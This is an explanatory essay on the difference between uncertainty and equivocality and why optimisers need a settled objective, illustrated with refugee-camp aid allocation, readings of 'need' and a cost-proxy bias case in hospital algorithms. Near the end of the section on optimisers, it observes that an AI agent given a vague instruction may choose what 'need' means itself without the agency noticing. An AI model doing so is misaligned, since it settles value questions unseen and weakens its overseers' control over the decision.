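# Equivocality and uncertainty: why AI optimisation fails when a decision turns on what a need or a goal means

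## Missing answers and conflicting meanings

Uncertainty and equivocality both make decisions hard. Under uncertainty, people agree on the question but lack the answer. Under equivocality, they interpret the same situation in conflicting ways, so they disagree about which question to ask. A hospital faces uncertainty if it does not know how many patients on its waiting list have a tumour, and scans will reduce that uncertainty. It faces equivocality if its doctors cannot agree whether the patient who most "needs" surgery is the one closest to death or the one with the most years to gain, and more scans may not resolve that disagreement.

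Organisation theorists worked out the distinction between uncertainty and equivocality in the 1970s and 1980s, mainly to explain how companies handle information. It matters for artificial intelligence because a system that searches for the best option needs someone to tell it what "best" means. The distinction raises the question of whether AI can help people decide what "best" means or can only help with the search.

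### Twenty questions and a disputed goal

The standard definitions come from the management scholars Daft and Lengel (1986). In *Organizational Information Requirements, Media Richness and Structural Design*, they argued that organisations process information both to reduce uncertainty and to reduce equivocality.

Their model of uncertainty is the game of twenty questions, which psychologists had already used in the laboratory. A player tries to identify an unknown object by asking yes-or-no questions. Each answer raises the chance of naming the object by a calculable amount. A question that splits the remaining candidates in half yields one bit of information, and twenty such answers single out one object among 2²⁰, a little over a million. Once the player has named the object, no uncertainty remains.

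Daft and Lengel define equivocality as the existence of multiple and conflicting interpretations of an organisational situation. Yes-or-no questions no longer work, because the participants are unsure what to ask and the situation is too ill-defined to give a clear answer. When setting goals, for example, managers from engineering, marketing and production may disagree about which ones the company should stress, and no outside data will settle the matter. If the engineers want fewer defects and the marketers want a larger market share, a study can measure both without establishing which one the company exists to improve. Daft and Lengel suggest that to reproduce equivocality in a laboratory, an experimenter would have to give the players contradictory instructions or leave them to invent the game themselves.

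They also put the contrast formally, treating a decision as a space with one dimension for each variable that matters to it. Uncertainty is not knowing a variable's value, and equivocality is not knowing whether the variable exists in the space. In the example, the company faces uncertainty if it doesn't know the defect rate, and equivocality if it hasn't settled whether the defect rate is one of the things it is trying to improve.

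The formal version differs slightly from the verbal definition, because whether a variable belongs in a problem can be a factual question. If a firm's invoices contain too many errors, for example, someone can check its records to see whether frequent price changes are related. The managers who disagree over company goals, however, could agree on every fact about causes and still disagree. Equivocality is resistant to data because interpretations conflict, whereas a missing variable that nobody has yet thought to check is closer to uncertainty.

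### From Shannon's channel to Weick's organisations

The idea of uncertainty as missing information owes much to communication engineering, where "equivocation", a word very similar to "equivocality", already had a technical meaning. Claude Shannon's 1948 paper *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* defined equivocation as the uncertainty that remains about what a sender transmitted once the receiver has the signal. It is the conditional entropy H<sub>y</sub>(x), where x is the message sent and y the signal received.

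Shannon's example is a channel that carries 1,000 binary symbols a second, with zeros and ones equally likely, and gets one in a hundred wrong. It is tempting to say that the channel loses ten bits a second, one for each error. The true loss is larger, because the receiver does not know which symbols are wrong. For each symbol the remaining uncertainty is

−(0.99 log₂ 0.99 + 0.01 log₂ 0.01) ≈ 0.081 bits,

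which makes 81 bits a second and leaves 919 that get through. Shannon then proved that extra data can repair the damage. An observer who sees both ends of the line, and who has a second channel with a capacity equal to the equivocation, can send enough information to correct all but an arbitrarily small fraction of the errors.

Shannon's equivocation, despite its name, is a case of uncertainty, because there is a fact about which symbol the sender chose, and the receiver can recover it with more data. In his commentary in *The Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Shannon and Weaver, 1949), Warren Weaver separates the technical problem of how accurately symbols are transmitted from the semantic problem of how precisely they convey the desired meaning. Shannon's theory leaves out the semantic problem.

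The organisation theorist Jay Galbraith applied the engineering idea to management. In 1977 he defined uncertainty as the difference between the information a task requires and the information the organisation already has. When the difference is large, the organisation has to ask many questions and collect many answers. Daft and Lengel point out that this definition assumes that managers can pose questions and obtain answers. They contrast it with a 1976 study by Henry Mintzberg and colleagues of 25 organisational decisions. In many of these, the managers had almost nothing to start from and had to work out for themselves what the problem was.

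The social psychologist Karl Weick gave the rival account, in which organising consists of coping with multiple meanings. In *Sensemaking, Organizing, and Surpassing*, Weick (2020) recalls how he defined organising in successive editions of his main book. In 1969 it was the resolving of equivocality through people's interlocking behaviour. By 1979 it was "a consensually validated grammar for reducing equivocality", where a grammar is a set of shared rules for fitting actions together. Weick deliberately kept the word "equivocality", which means being open to more than one meaning. "Ambiguity", he explains in *Unplugged*, his review of his own book, can suggest that there is no meaning at all. In this account, managers talk until they have created an interpretation they can act on, whereas Galbraith's managers would go and find the answer.

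### The grid

Daft and Lengel combined the two accounts by treating uncertainty and equivocality as separate dimensions. Crossing them gives four kinds of situation, and each needs a different way of handling information.

| | Low uncertainty | High uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| **High equivocality** | Whether to acquire another company: managers exchange opinions until they agree on what problem the purchase would solve | Launching a new product: managers gather data and also argue over what the data mean |
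| **Low equivocality** | Running a routine technology in a stable market: staff follow standing rules and read regular reports | Rising turnover among clerical staff: managers survey the people who leave |

Uncertainty and equivocality are harder to separate in the cases than in the framework's cells. Daft and Lengel offer the acquisition as a matter on which "no data can say for sure", but part of what the managers want to know is a forecast. An analyst can at least narrow down whether the two firms' customers overlap or what the purchase would do to costs. The staff-turnover case starts with missing data but can turn into a dispute about meaning. A survey may show that most leavers had found better-paid work, and the managers may then disagree about whether the company has a pay problem or has simply been a good place to start a career. Daft and Lengel kept the two dimensions apart for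 analysis but wrote that they are undoubtedly related in the real world, since equivocal situations may call for some new data and new data may call for fresh interpretation.

Most important decisions involve both uncertainty and equivocality, and it is useful to separate the two. A bank deciding on a loan is uncertain how likely the applicant is to default. It may also have to decide whether a lending rule that turns down more applicants from one ethnic group is "unjustified", and a more accurate default model does not determine what that word means.

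Its authors called the grid a hypothesised framework and said that nobody had yet tested how organisational structure relates to the reduction of either condition. They did have some supporting studies, including one from 1981 in which Daft and Norman Macintosh found that people in organisations used qualitative information for equivocal issues and quantitative information for clear ones. That finding is evidence of what managers prefer, but it does not establish that numbers could never have helped.

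### Near relatives

Several other terms sit close to equivocality, and the literatures that use them do not always agree.

Economists use "risk" for situations with known probabilities, such as a bet on a fair roulette wheel. Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, applies when the decision-maker has no sound basis for assigning probabilities, as with the success of an unprecedented venture. Decision theorists use "ambiguity" when the probabilities are unknown or only partly known. The usual example is a bet on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn with an undisclosed mix of colours. In all three cases the question has a settled meaning, just as everyone betting on the urn knows what it means for the ball to be red.

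Equivocality also differs from vagueness. A vague word such as "tall" has borderline cases, so two people who understand it the same way may both be unsure whether a particular man is tall. A word can be equivocal even when each of its meanings is precise. "Need" could mean the risk of death within a year or the years of life that treatment would add. Both definitions can be precise enough to program, yet they can lead to different patients being chosen.

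Organisation theorists use "ambiguity" for something much closer to equivocality than to the urn example. Cappellaro, Compagni and Vaara (2023), in *Ambiguity in Organization Theory*, observe that the field has often used the two words interchangeably. They treat equivocality as the type of ambiguity in which people can interpret a situation or cue in several ways, and they follow earlier writers in tying uncertainty to a lack of facts. Readers who move between this literature and decision theory have to check which sense is meant, because collecting more facts may not resolve a dispute over a goal, even though it helps in the urn example, where it means drawing more balls.

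### How the distinction reached computing

Daft and Lengel ranked ways of communicating by "richness", meaning the capacity to change people's understanding within a given time. Face-to-face talk ranked highest and numerical documents lowest. Formal information systems, which for them included computer reports, budgets and databases, ranked near the bottom. They wrote that such systems do not reduce equivocality, because equivocal issues are hard to measure and to communicate through impersonal channels. This reason concerns the computer systems of 1986, which produced tables of figures at regular intervals, and does not automatically apply to a program that can hold a conversation.

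Within three years, researchers in information systems were applying the distinction. Agarwal and Tanniru (1989), in *Technological Support for Decision Making in the Presence of Uncertainty and Equivocality*, renamed equivocality "definitional uncertainty", meaning doubt about which variables are relevant, and called the ordinary kind "domain uncertainty", meaning doubt about their values. They argued that a decision-maker has to deal with the definitions first, since one cannot look up the value of a variable one has not identified. They recommended databases and modelling tools for uncertainty. For equivocality they recommended group decision support systems, which help several people communicate, compare criteria and reach a consensus, and expert systems, which store specialists' opinions. Much of the software's job in equivocal cases was therefore to help people talk to one another.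 However, the new name classes disagreement about meaning as something not yet known, which hides the difference between the invoice errors and the company goals.

In *The role of decision support systems in an indeterminate world* (2007), Michael Zack proposed that computer-based tools suit decisions marked by uncertainty and complexity, while approaches centred on people may be more appropriate for ambiguity and equivocality. The paper includes a case study of a price-quoting system at a leasing company. Zack added that organisations must integrate the two approaches tightly if they are to learn.

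A decade later, *Artificial intelligence and the future of work* (Jarrahi, 2018) argued that AI has the advantage in handling complexity because of its computing power and analytical approach. It left both uncertainty and equivocality to people, because they bring a more holistic and intuitive approach. Jarrahi therefore agrees with Zack about equivocality but not about uncertainty. The case for leaving uncertainty to people has weakened since 2018, as AI systems have become much better at prediction and at finding information. In a more recent essay, *Designing for human-AI symbiosis*, Jarrahi lists contextual judgement, ethical reasoning and the ability to revise goals among human strengths, which keeps people in charge of what a decision is for.

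The strongest and newest version of the division comes from *Metis AI*, published in May 2026 by Xiang Li of Massachusetts General Hospital. *Metis AI* describes tasks that people perform entirely on computers but that resist automation, and names them after *metis*, the Greek word for practical knowledge that depends on context. The category includes planning a cancer patient's treatment with a divided family but excludes classifying a scan. Li (2026) takes the distinction between uncertainty and equivocality from Weick and calls it the cleanest single boundary between the work AI can do reliably and the work it cannot. AI can help people who lack only facts, but "if the bottleneck is conflicting interpretations, AI cannot." In Li's view, more data will not resolve equivocality, and only people negotiating meaning together can reduce it. Li argues that better models will not change this,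 because the obstacle lies in human institutions rather than in the machines.

Li's paper is a conceptual argument without experiments. It applies social theory to cases such as the distribution of medical supplies between refugee camps, and its ratings of how far each task resists automation are Li's own judgements. The boundary claim is best treated as a thesis to test, and its wording needs some care before anyone tests it.

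The claim worth testing is that AI "cannot" end a conflict between interpretations. Li still sees a use for AI when interpretations conflict, and elsewhere describes it analysing data, modelling scenarios and drafting to support a person who decides.

The thesis also risks being circular. Li accepts that tasks move across the boundary over time, as simple tax preparation largely has, and explains that a task moves when its essential difficulty turns out to be matching patterns against well-labelled examples. By that rule, any AI success could be taken to show that the task had never been truly equivocal, so no result would count against the thesis. Avoiding this requires identifying equivocality without looking at how well AI performs. A workable test is whether informed people who accept the same facts still disagree about what the situation means. The thesis would then be that no AI system,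 however capable, can settle such a disagreement, and that only the people involved can.

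## What an optimiser must be given before it can start

Li's thesis concerns who can settle a disagreement about meaning, but an optimiser needs the settled meaning as an input before it can start. An optimiser is any system that searches for the option that makes a given quantity, called the objective, as large or as small as possible. Examples include a route planner that minimises driving time and a program that divides medicine between hospitals to save the most lives. "Driving time" is hard to misunderstand, but each definite interpretation of "need" gives an optimiser a different objective.

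### The four inputs

The list of inputs is older than AI. Herbert Simon, who studied organisations and helped to found AI research, divided a decision into listing the alternatives, working out what would follow from each, and comparing the results. The fullest version of this model assumes that the decision-maker already knows every alternative, the probability of every consequence and how much each consequence is worth. *Making Choices Rational*, an article on how such ideas passed between management and computing, cites the organisation theorist James March for this description.

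Simon objected that nobody can gather and process that much information, and he looked to computers for help. Faster computers have since overcome much of that limit, but they don't help determine the last item on March's list, which is how much each consequence is worth.

For a decision about medical supplies, an optimiser needs:

1. The options, which are the possible ways of dividing the stock. Records can show what is in the warehouse and which roads are open, but someone has to think of the options.
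2. A model of outcomes, which predicts what each option would lead to. Data can supply most of this, including how many people are ill and how well the treatment works.
3. The constraints, which rule some options out. The size of the stock is a fact, while a rule that every camp must receive something is a policy.
4. The objective. A poll can show how many people favour each candidate, but adopting the most popular one is a further decision, about how to decide.

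The objective also affects the other inputs. An agency that wants to minimise deaths has no reason to model pain, so it will lack the data it needs if it is later asked to minimise suffering. Even the best way to train a predictive model depends on how it will be used. Bryan and Gans (2026), in *Training AI for When Humans Will Use It*, find that making an AI's predictions as accurate as possible across the board is generally not the best policy, because their value depends on the decision they inform.

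Systems that learn by trial and error also need an objective, in the form of a reward. *Designing an efficient and equitable humanitarian supply chain dynamically via reinforcement learning* (2025) notes that efficiency, meaning a timely response, seems to conflict with equity, meaning attention to underserved people, and uses cost-benefit analysis to combine them. The designers must choose how to combine the two before the program can learn which deliveries score well.

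An optimiser also needs a definition of fairness. *Sequential Fair Allocation and Routing in Nonprofit Operations* (2026) compares two objectives for sharing out supplies, measuring each customer's result as the percentage of demand met. One objective made the final shares much fairer with almost no loss of efficiency. The other showed the opposite trade-off when fairness was judged by how the shares looked in advance. A programmer asked for a fair allocation would still need to know which objective the client meant.

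### Li's refugee camps

Li's main example of equivocality in aid work is a hypothetical disease outbreak in three refugee camps. A humanitarian organisation has limited medical supplies, and the objective is to save the most lives. An optimisation algorithm recommends sending 60% of the supplies to Camp A, which has the highest infection rate, 30% to Camp B and 10% to Camp C.

Camp C, however, contains a persecuted ethnic minority, and Li argues that putting it last may violate the humanitarian principle of impartiality. Local governments have inflated their casualty numbers. The organisation must answer to the refugees, has to negotiate the split of supplies with camp leaders whose trust took years to build, and cannot recall supplies once it has sent them. Li concludes that the algorithm deals with uncertainty, while the real difficulty is what "need" means under these conditions.

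The case involves both kinds of problem. An inflated casualty figure is false, and an honest count would correct it. But people could agree on every number and still dispute the minority's claim that persecution adds to a camp's need. Appealing to impartiality does not settle this, because impartiality means giving aid according to need alone, and the dispute is about what counts as need.

The percentages do not show which reading produced them. Suppose the organisation has 100 doses. If the camps have 600, 300 and 100 patients, a 60/30/10 split gives every patient a one-in-ten chance of a dose. If they have 60, 30 and 500 patients, the same split provides doses for everyone in Camps A and B but only one patient in fifty in Camp C. A camp leader who sees only the recommendation cannot tell whether Camp C has few patients or comes last in the ranking.

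Falling budgets are making such choices more common. Nowak (2026) reports in *AllotNet* that humanitarian aid from the main donor governments fell by 35.8% in 2025. In its overview for 2026, the United Nations counts 239 million people in need and aims to help 135 million of them, with a narrower core plan for 87 million. Nowak argues that nobody can set priorities on this scale by hand, and that the decision about who gets help first is therefore moving into software.

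### One set of facts, three plans

Li's case contains no patient numbers or treatment effects, so it cannot show how much the choice of reading matters. The figures below are invented for illustration. An agency has 600 treatments for 1,200 patients, and each patient can use one.

| | Camp A | Camp B | Camp C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 600 | 300 | 300 |
| Risk of death without treatment | 12% | 10% | 20% |
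| Deaths averted per treatment | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |

Patients in Camp C are in the most danger but gain the least from treatment, perhaps because they reach a clinic late. If nobody receives treatment, the agency can expect 72 deaths in Camp A, 30 in Camp B and 60 in Camp C, or 162 in all.

Suppose first that need means capacity to benefit, so the objective is to avert the most deaths. Each treatment does the most good in Camp A, which has enough patients to use the whole stock. All 600 treatments go there and avert 600 × 0.10 = 60 deaths.

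On a second reading, every patient has an equal claim. There is one treatment for every two patients, so each patient gets a one-in-two chance and the camps receive 300, 150 and 150 treatments. This averts 30 + 12 + 7.5 = 49.5 deaths.

On a third reading, the neediest patients are those most likely to die without treatment. Camp C gets the first 300 treatments, and the other 300 go to Camp A, which has the next-highest risk. This averts 15 + 30 = 45 deaths.

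| Reading | Split (A/B/C) | Deaths averted | Average untreated risk of those treated | Gap between camps' chances of treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most deaths averted | 600/0/0 | **60** | 12% | 100 points |
| Equal chance | 300/150/150 | 49.5 | 13.5% | **0 points** |
| Highest risk first | 300/0/300 | 45 | **16%** | 100 points |

Each plan comes first on its own measure. The first plan leads in the deaths-averted column, but that column measures the first reading's objective, so it doesn't show that the plan is better overall. Someone who thinks aid should go to the people in greatest danger can point to the next column, where the first plan comes last.

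All three readings have supporters. *How to Fairly Allocate Scarce Medical Resources* draws on eight allocation principles that the ethicist Govind Persad and colleagues compiled, including saving the most lives, holding a lottery and treating the sickest first. Persad's group rejected "sickest first", partly because it ignores a patient's prognosis. *The Fair Allocation of Scarce Medical Resources* describes a survey in Jordan in which "sickest first" was the most popular principle for donor organs, with 48.5% of respondents ranking it as the most important and 1.3% choosing random allocation. *Ethics of allocation of donor organs* finds that favouring the worst-off and maximising total benefit often conflict.

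Support for lotteries also varies from country to country. In *Lottery or Triage?*, Thomas, Roope and colleagues (2025) asked 15,380 people in 14 countries about a clinic with 500 vaccines for 1,000 nurses. Half rated their agreement with a lottery, on a scale from 0 to 100, and half rated their agreement with a committee of physicians that would pick the nurses likely to benefit most. The lottery averaged 37 and the committee 61. The committee scored higher in every country, but the lottery's score ranged from 21 in Chile to 62 in India. Such surveys measure how common each view is, but they leave open whether an agency working in Chile and India should use one rule or two.

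A more powerful optimiser would not help with the camps, since a spreadsheet can already find the best plan under each reading. Nowak's work shows how well the search can go once someone has fixed the values. The AllotNet model is designed to learn how people weigh seven ethical criteria from their answers to aid dilemmas. A planner then builds a queue of households for human review. Nowak tested it on a simulated population whose moral preferences he had written down in advance, and the planner achieved 99.4% of the best possible result. Nobody has yet trained the model on real answers, for which, Nowak writes, "there is no answer key". He also calls the choice of the seven criteria normative, meaning it expresses a view about what ought to matter.

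### What a survey is worth

Data still matter a great deal once the agency has chosen a reading, and decision theory can put a number on how much. The value of information is how much better a decision is expected to turn out if a fact is learned before deciding. For a fact that a survey would reveal with certainty, the formula is

E[max<sub>x</sub> u(x, θ)] − max<sub>x</sub> E[u(x, θ)],

where x is the plan, θ is the unknown fact, u is the score of a plan given that fact, and E is the average over the possible values of θ. The first term is the average score of someone who learns the fact and then picks the best plan. The second is the best average score available to someone who has to pick first.

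Suppose the agency wants to avert the most deaths but does not know whether Camp A has 600 cases or 300, and thinks the two equally likely. If it sends all 600 treatments to Camp A, it averts 60 deaths if there are 600 cases and 30 if there are 300, when half the treatments are wasted, for an average of 45. If it sends 300 to each camp, it averts 54 deaths either way, 30 in Camp A and 24 in Camp B. No other split does better, because each treatment beyond the first 300 in Camp A has only an even chance of being needed, and so averts 0.05 deaths on average, compared with 0.08 in Camp B.

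A survey of Camp A would let the agency avert 60 deaths if there are 600 cases and 54 if there are 300. The average is 57, three more than the agency could expect to avert without the survey. If the survey would delay treatment long enough to cause more than three additional deaths, the agency should go ahead without it.

The same survey has a different value under the other readings. If the patients at highest risk come first, Camp C gets 300 treatments and Camp A gets the rest whether it has 300 cases or 600, so the survey is worth nothing because it cannot change the plan. If every patient should have an equal chance, the survey does affect the plan. The correct split is 300/150/150 if Camp A has 600 cases and 200/200/200 if it has 300. Without the survey, an agency that uses its whole stock will leave an average gap of at least about 17 percentage points between the camps' chances of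 treatment. The survey would remove that gap. Comparing those 17 points with the three lives requires deciding how many deaths a given amount of inequality is worth.

Falcy (2021), in *Using social values in the prioritization of research*, found a similar effect in a model of a fishery for steelhead, a sea-going trout. An analysis of the fish population alone found survival to ages one, two and three equally important to measure. Falcy then added three alternative functions for how people might weigh a bigger catch against the risk of a declining population. Survival to age one was the most valuable to know under one function, while survival to age two came slightly ahead under another when existing estimates were poor.

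Health economists routinely use value of information methods. Jackson, Johnson and colleagues (2021), in *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research*, say that to use them in a choice between policies, the decision-maker must be willing to convert all the relevant outcomes into one metric, or into two that can be traded off directly. Their example is NICE, the British body that assesses whether treatments are worth their cost, which at the time valued a year of life in good health at around £20,000 to £30,000. With a figure like that, analysts can calculate whether a new trial is worth paying for. *A Pragmatic Bayesian Adaptive Trial Design Based on the Value of Information* applies the same reasoning to a trial already under way and would stop it once even perfect information is worth too little to justify continuing.

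The number of cases in Camp A is irrelevant to which of the three readings the agency should adopt. An analyst could put weights on the readings and maximise the combined score, but someone would still have to choose the weights.

Li also objects that optimisers commit too early when a decision is irreversible. Citing the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, Li argues that standard expected-value optimisation treats a choice as a one-off calculation and so undervalues keeping options open. The objection applies when the optimiser's list of options leaves out waiting, but people can add it. Suppose the agency can send 300 treatments to Camp A now and hold the other 300 until the count arrives. The reserve then goes to Camp A if it has 600 cases and to Camp B if Camp A has 300, which averts 57 deaths on average if the delay does no harm. An optimiser with that option on its list will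 choose it as long as the delay causes fewer than three deaths.

### When facts change the reading

Facts and readings are less separate in practice than in the arithmetic, because people often choose a reading based on what they expect it to lead to. A doctor who favours treating the highest-risk patients first, assuming they also gain the most, may drop that plan on learning that it averts 45 deaths and another averts 60. Conversely, a manager who wants to avert the most deaths may learn that treatment works badly in Camp C because guards keep the minority away from the clinic. The manager may then object to a rule that makes mistreatment a reason to send less medicine.

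New facts can also make a disagreement irrelevant to the decision. If a better drug averted 0.12 deaths per treatment in Camp C, the plan that averts the most deaths would send 300 treatments to Camp C and 300 to Camp A, which is the split that "highest risk first" already recommends. The two sides would still disagree about what need means, but they could approve the same plan.

According to an essay on the economics blog Knowledge Problem, people who delegate tasks to AI agents often cannot state their objectives fully in advance and discover them by observing outcomes. This gives the agency a reason to run the optimiser under every proposed reading and show people the results before they choose. Each run still needs an objective, but that objective can be provisional.

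Facts change a person's position by bearing on something that person already cares about. The doctor changes position because deaths matter to the doctor. A colleague who believes that every patient has an equal claim, and who already knew that a lottery prevents fewer deaths, learns nothing from the table that counts against that belief.

### Prediction and judgement

Economists make a similar distinction between prediction and judgement. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025), in *Machine Intelligence and Human Judgment*, define prediction as assigning probabilities to outcomes, and judgement as assigning values to their consequences. RCR Wireless quotes an anecdote from one of their books, in which the owner of Michael Jordan's basketball team asked him whether he would take a pill for a terrible headache if nine pills in the bottle would cure him and one would kill him. Jordan had the probabilities,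 but he answered that it depended how bad the headache was, which is a question about the payoffs.

The formal version is in an earlier paper. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018), in *Prediction, Judgment and Complexity*, start from the standard problem of choosing the action x that maximises

∫ u(x, θ) dF(θ | s),

where θ is again the unknown state of the world, s is a prediction, and F(θ | s) is the probability distribution over states in the light of that prediction. Textbooks usually take the payoff function u as known. The paper asks how the decision-maker comes to know it, and uses "judgement" for the costly work of finding out.

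One of its examples is a bank deciding whether to approve a card payment that may be fraudulent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model puts the chance of fraud at 5%. An honest payment is then 19 times as likely as a fraudulent one, so the bank should approve if a fraud costs less than 19 times as much as refusing an honest customer. If a fraud costs $500 and a wrongful refusal costs $20, the bank should refuse. If a wrongful refusal costs $50 instead, it should approve, even though the predicted chance of fraud is still 5%.

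This division only partly overlaps with the one between uncertainty and equivocality. A bank can study its records to see how many customers leave after a wrongful refusal, so some of what the paper counts as judgement is missing information. The model also has a single decision-maker, whose payoffs exist and can be discovered with enough thought. The refugee camps have several parties with different payoff functions, and each party may already know its own.

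The 2018 paper assumes rather than shows that only humans can exercise judgement, because AI then had no way to infer a utility function that people hold. The same economists have since changed their description. In *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025) separate payoff judgement, which is knowing what to do in a given state, from opportunity judgement, which is spotting a chance to start or improve something. They write that generative AI "provides aspects of both", and they point out that full automation requires someone to specify the judgement in advance.

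A fraud model outputs a probability, and the bank supplies the payoffs. A language model can now output a finished recommendation with reasons, which *Rethinking Professional Information Processing in the Age of Generative AI* (2026) describes as a pre-formed professional judgement. That output includes the values behind the recommendation, whether or not anyone chose them.

Hill (2026), in *Judgement in the Age of Jev*, offers a finer division to suit such systems. Jev is a commercial model, announced in September 2026, that makes quick structured decisions such as scoring and ranking for other software to act on. Hill distinguishes four activities, which the camp example can illustrate:

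- Prediction estimates how many people in Camp C will die without treatment.
- Evaluation ranks the possible plans by deaths averted, or by some other stated criterion.
- Judgement determines whether deaths averted is the right criterion and what to conclude from the ranking.
- Authorisation decides whether the grounds are good enough to send the trucks.

Hill argues that machines are reducing the effort required for evaluation as well as prediction, and that the effort required for the other two need not fall at the same rate. A program can check thousands of plans against a criterion without establishing that the criterion is the right one. Extra evaluators may add little even to the checking. Hill cites a 2026 study in which nine leading language models, acting as judges, supplied about as much information as two independent votes, because they tended to make the same mistakes. The paper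 is a conceptual synthesis with no experiments of its own. It does not reserve judgement for people, since Hill allows that automated systems may come to set or adapt some criteria themselves.

An optimiser cannot start without a reading of its goal, but an AI agent can supply that reading itself. A conventional program does not run without an objective, whereas an AI agent told to "send the medicine where the need is greatest" can write one, perhaps deaths averted, and produce a plan within minutes. The agency that gave the instruction may not notice that the agent has chosen what "need" means.

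## What "need" can mean, and what follows from programming one meaning

An AI agent told to send medicine "where the need is greatest" has several established meanings to choose from. Administrators and researchers were using at least four of them half a century ago, often without making clear which one they had in mind. Bradshaw (1972), in *A taxonomy of social need*, separated them:

- Normative need: an expert sets a desirable standard, such as a minimum diet, and anyone who falls below it is in need.
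- Felt need: people say, when asked, that they need the service.
- Expressed need: people act on the feeling, for example by joining a waiting list.
- Comparative need: a person lacks a service that others with the same characteristics already receive.

Each definition misses some people or counts too many. Experts disagree, and may judge working-class lives by middle-class norms. People may not know that a service exists, or may not want to admit that they have lost some independence. A housing waiting list can include applicants who have since found a home and leave out people the rules bar from applying. Comparative need uses the current level of service as its standard, even if that level is too low everywhere.

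Drawing on an earlier article by Ronald Walton, Bradshaw rejects the idea that the expert's definition is the real one and the other three are rough ways of estimating it. The statement "X is in need" includes a judgement that X's condition conflicts with the society's values and ought to change, even though it sounds like a statement of fact, so two experts can agree about the condition and still disagree about the need.

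### Badly off, or able to benefit

Health economists also distinguish being in poor health from being able to benefit from care. Culyer (2001), in *Equity*, argues that people need health care only for what it can accomplish. A very sick patient does not need a treatment that cannot help. Capacity to benefit is the difference between a person's expected health with care and without it, so measuring this capacity requires a forecast as well as a diagnosis.

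These meanings can lead to different conclusions about the same patient. Suppose an 82-year-old woman has a badly worn knee and advanced heart failure, and a hospital wants to know whether she needs a knee replacement.

| Reading of need | Relevant fact | Does she need the operation? |
|---|---|---|
| Normative | The damage to her knee passes the threshold in the surgeons' guideline | Yes |
| Felt | She puts the pain down to age and does not want surgery | No |
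| Expressed | She has never asked for a referral | No |
| Comparative | Patients with similar X-rays and pain have had the operation | Yes |
| Ill health | She is sicker than almost everyone on the waiting list | Yes, ahead of most others |
| Capacity to benefit | Surgery is dangerous for her, and her heart would limit her walking even with a new knee | Hardly, if at all |

The hospital could know all six facts for certain and still not know whether to put her on the list. Bradshaw marks each of his four kinds of need as present (+) or absent (−), which makes her case + − − +. His example of that combination is a health visitor calling on a new mother who does not want the visit.

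Even "felt need" can be read in more than one way. HealthKnowledge's *Concepts of Need and Social Justice*, a public health teaching resource, gives knee pain itself as an example. On that reading the woman has a felt need, whereas Bradshaw would ask whether she feels a need for the service.

Culyer also distinguishes need from capacity to benefit, and defines need as the spending required to exhaust that capacity. He imagines two equally sick patients, Charlie and Dawn, whose treatment would cost the same. Dawn can recover fully, but Charlie can improve only modestly.

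Suppose, using invented numbers, that Dawn and Charlie both start at 40 on a 100-point health scale. The total budget is $10,000, which would raise Dawn to 100 or Charlie to 55, and smaller sums bring proportionate gains. Their needs are equal in Culyer's sense, so a rule of equal spending for equal need gives each of them $5,000. Dawn reaches 70 and Charlie 47.5, which leaves them 22.5 points apart although they started in equal health. Spending everything on Dawn produces the largest total gain, 60 points, but leaves Charlie at 40. Spending $8,000 on Charlie and $2,000 on Dawn brings both to 52, but the total gain is only 24 points.

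Oliver (2001) credits Culyer and Adam Wagstaff, among others, with showing that health inequalities may widen under a principle of equal access for equal need. At the time, the formulas that divided government funds among England's hundred or so health authorities were based on that principle. Culyer himself thinks policy should aim to make people's health more equal, though he accepts compromises where this would lower health overall. In *Efficiency, equity and equality in health and health care*, he examines six conflicting principles of equity, including allocation according to need.

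### When cost stood in for need

Programmers rarely have direct data on any of these meanings, so they use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the one they care about. The best-documented case is a commercial algorithm that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied its results from 2013 to 2015 at a large academic hospital (*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, 2019). By industry estimates, hospitals and insurers applied such tools to about 200 million people a year.

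The extra care included dedicated nurses and more appointments for patients with complex health needs. To find those patients, the algorithm used a year of insurance claims to predict each person's total medical costs for the following year. It did not use race. The hospital automatically identified the top 3% of scorers for the programme and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile.

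To measure bias, the researchers compared the health of Black and White patients with the same score. An unbiased score would satisfy

E[H | R, Black] = E[H | R, White],

where H is a measure of health, R is the score and E is the average. It did not. At the 97th percentile, the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes than White patients with the same score.

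When the researchers compared costs instead of health, the difference nearly disappeared. Among the top 5% of scores, Black patients later cost $35,541 and White patients $34,059. The algorithm predicted costs well for both groups, but Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, because they received less care, or different care. Obermeyer and colleagues point to other research on barriers such as transport, mistrust and discrimination, although they could not tell from their data how much each contributed.

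They then trained three new predictors, changing only the label, which is the outcome a model learns to predict. The table describes the 3% of patients that each predictor scored highest.

| Label | Black patients in the group | Share of everyone's costs | Share of everyone's active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | **16.5%** | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
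| Active chronic conditions | **26.7%** | 12.1% | **14.8%** |

Changing the label from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients. The more widely quoted increase, from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a separate simulation with the original algorithm. The researchers replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients from below it until the two groups were equally healthy at the margin. No predictor they trained produced a share as high as 46.5%.

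The case combines a measurement error with a choice of what to measure. If the hospital wants to find its sickest patients, cost is a poor measure of sickness, and it understates the sickness of Black patients in particular. Better health data can correct that error. But looking for the sickest patients is itself a choice. Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge that the programme existed partly to save money, which made predicting costs reasonable. For a manager who cared only about future spending, the cost label would measure almost exactly what they wanted to predict.

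Counting chronic conditions is also a choice about what need means. A patient whose asthma, arthritis and high blood pressure all flare up scores higher on that label than one whose only problem is heart failure. None of the three labels measures capacity to benefit. The health systems assumed that the patients with the greatest needs would gain the most from the programme, but that assumption fails for the woman with the worn knee. Perfect medical records would remove the measurement error, but the hospital would still have to decide which patients to look for.

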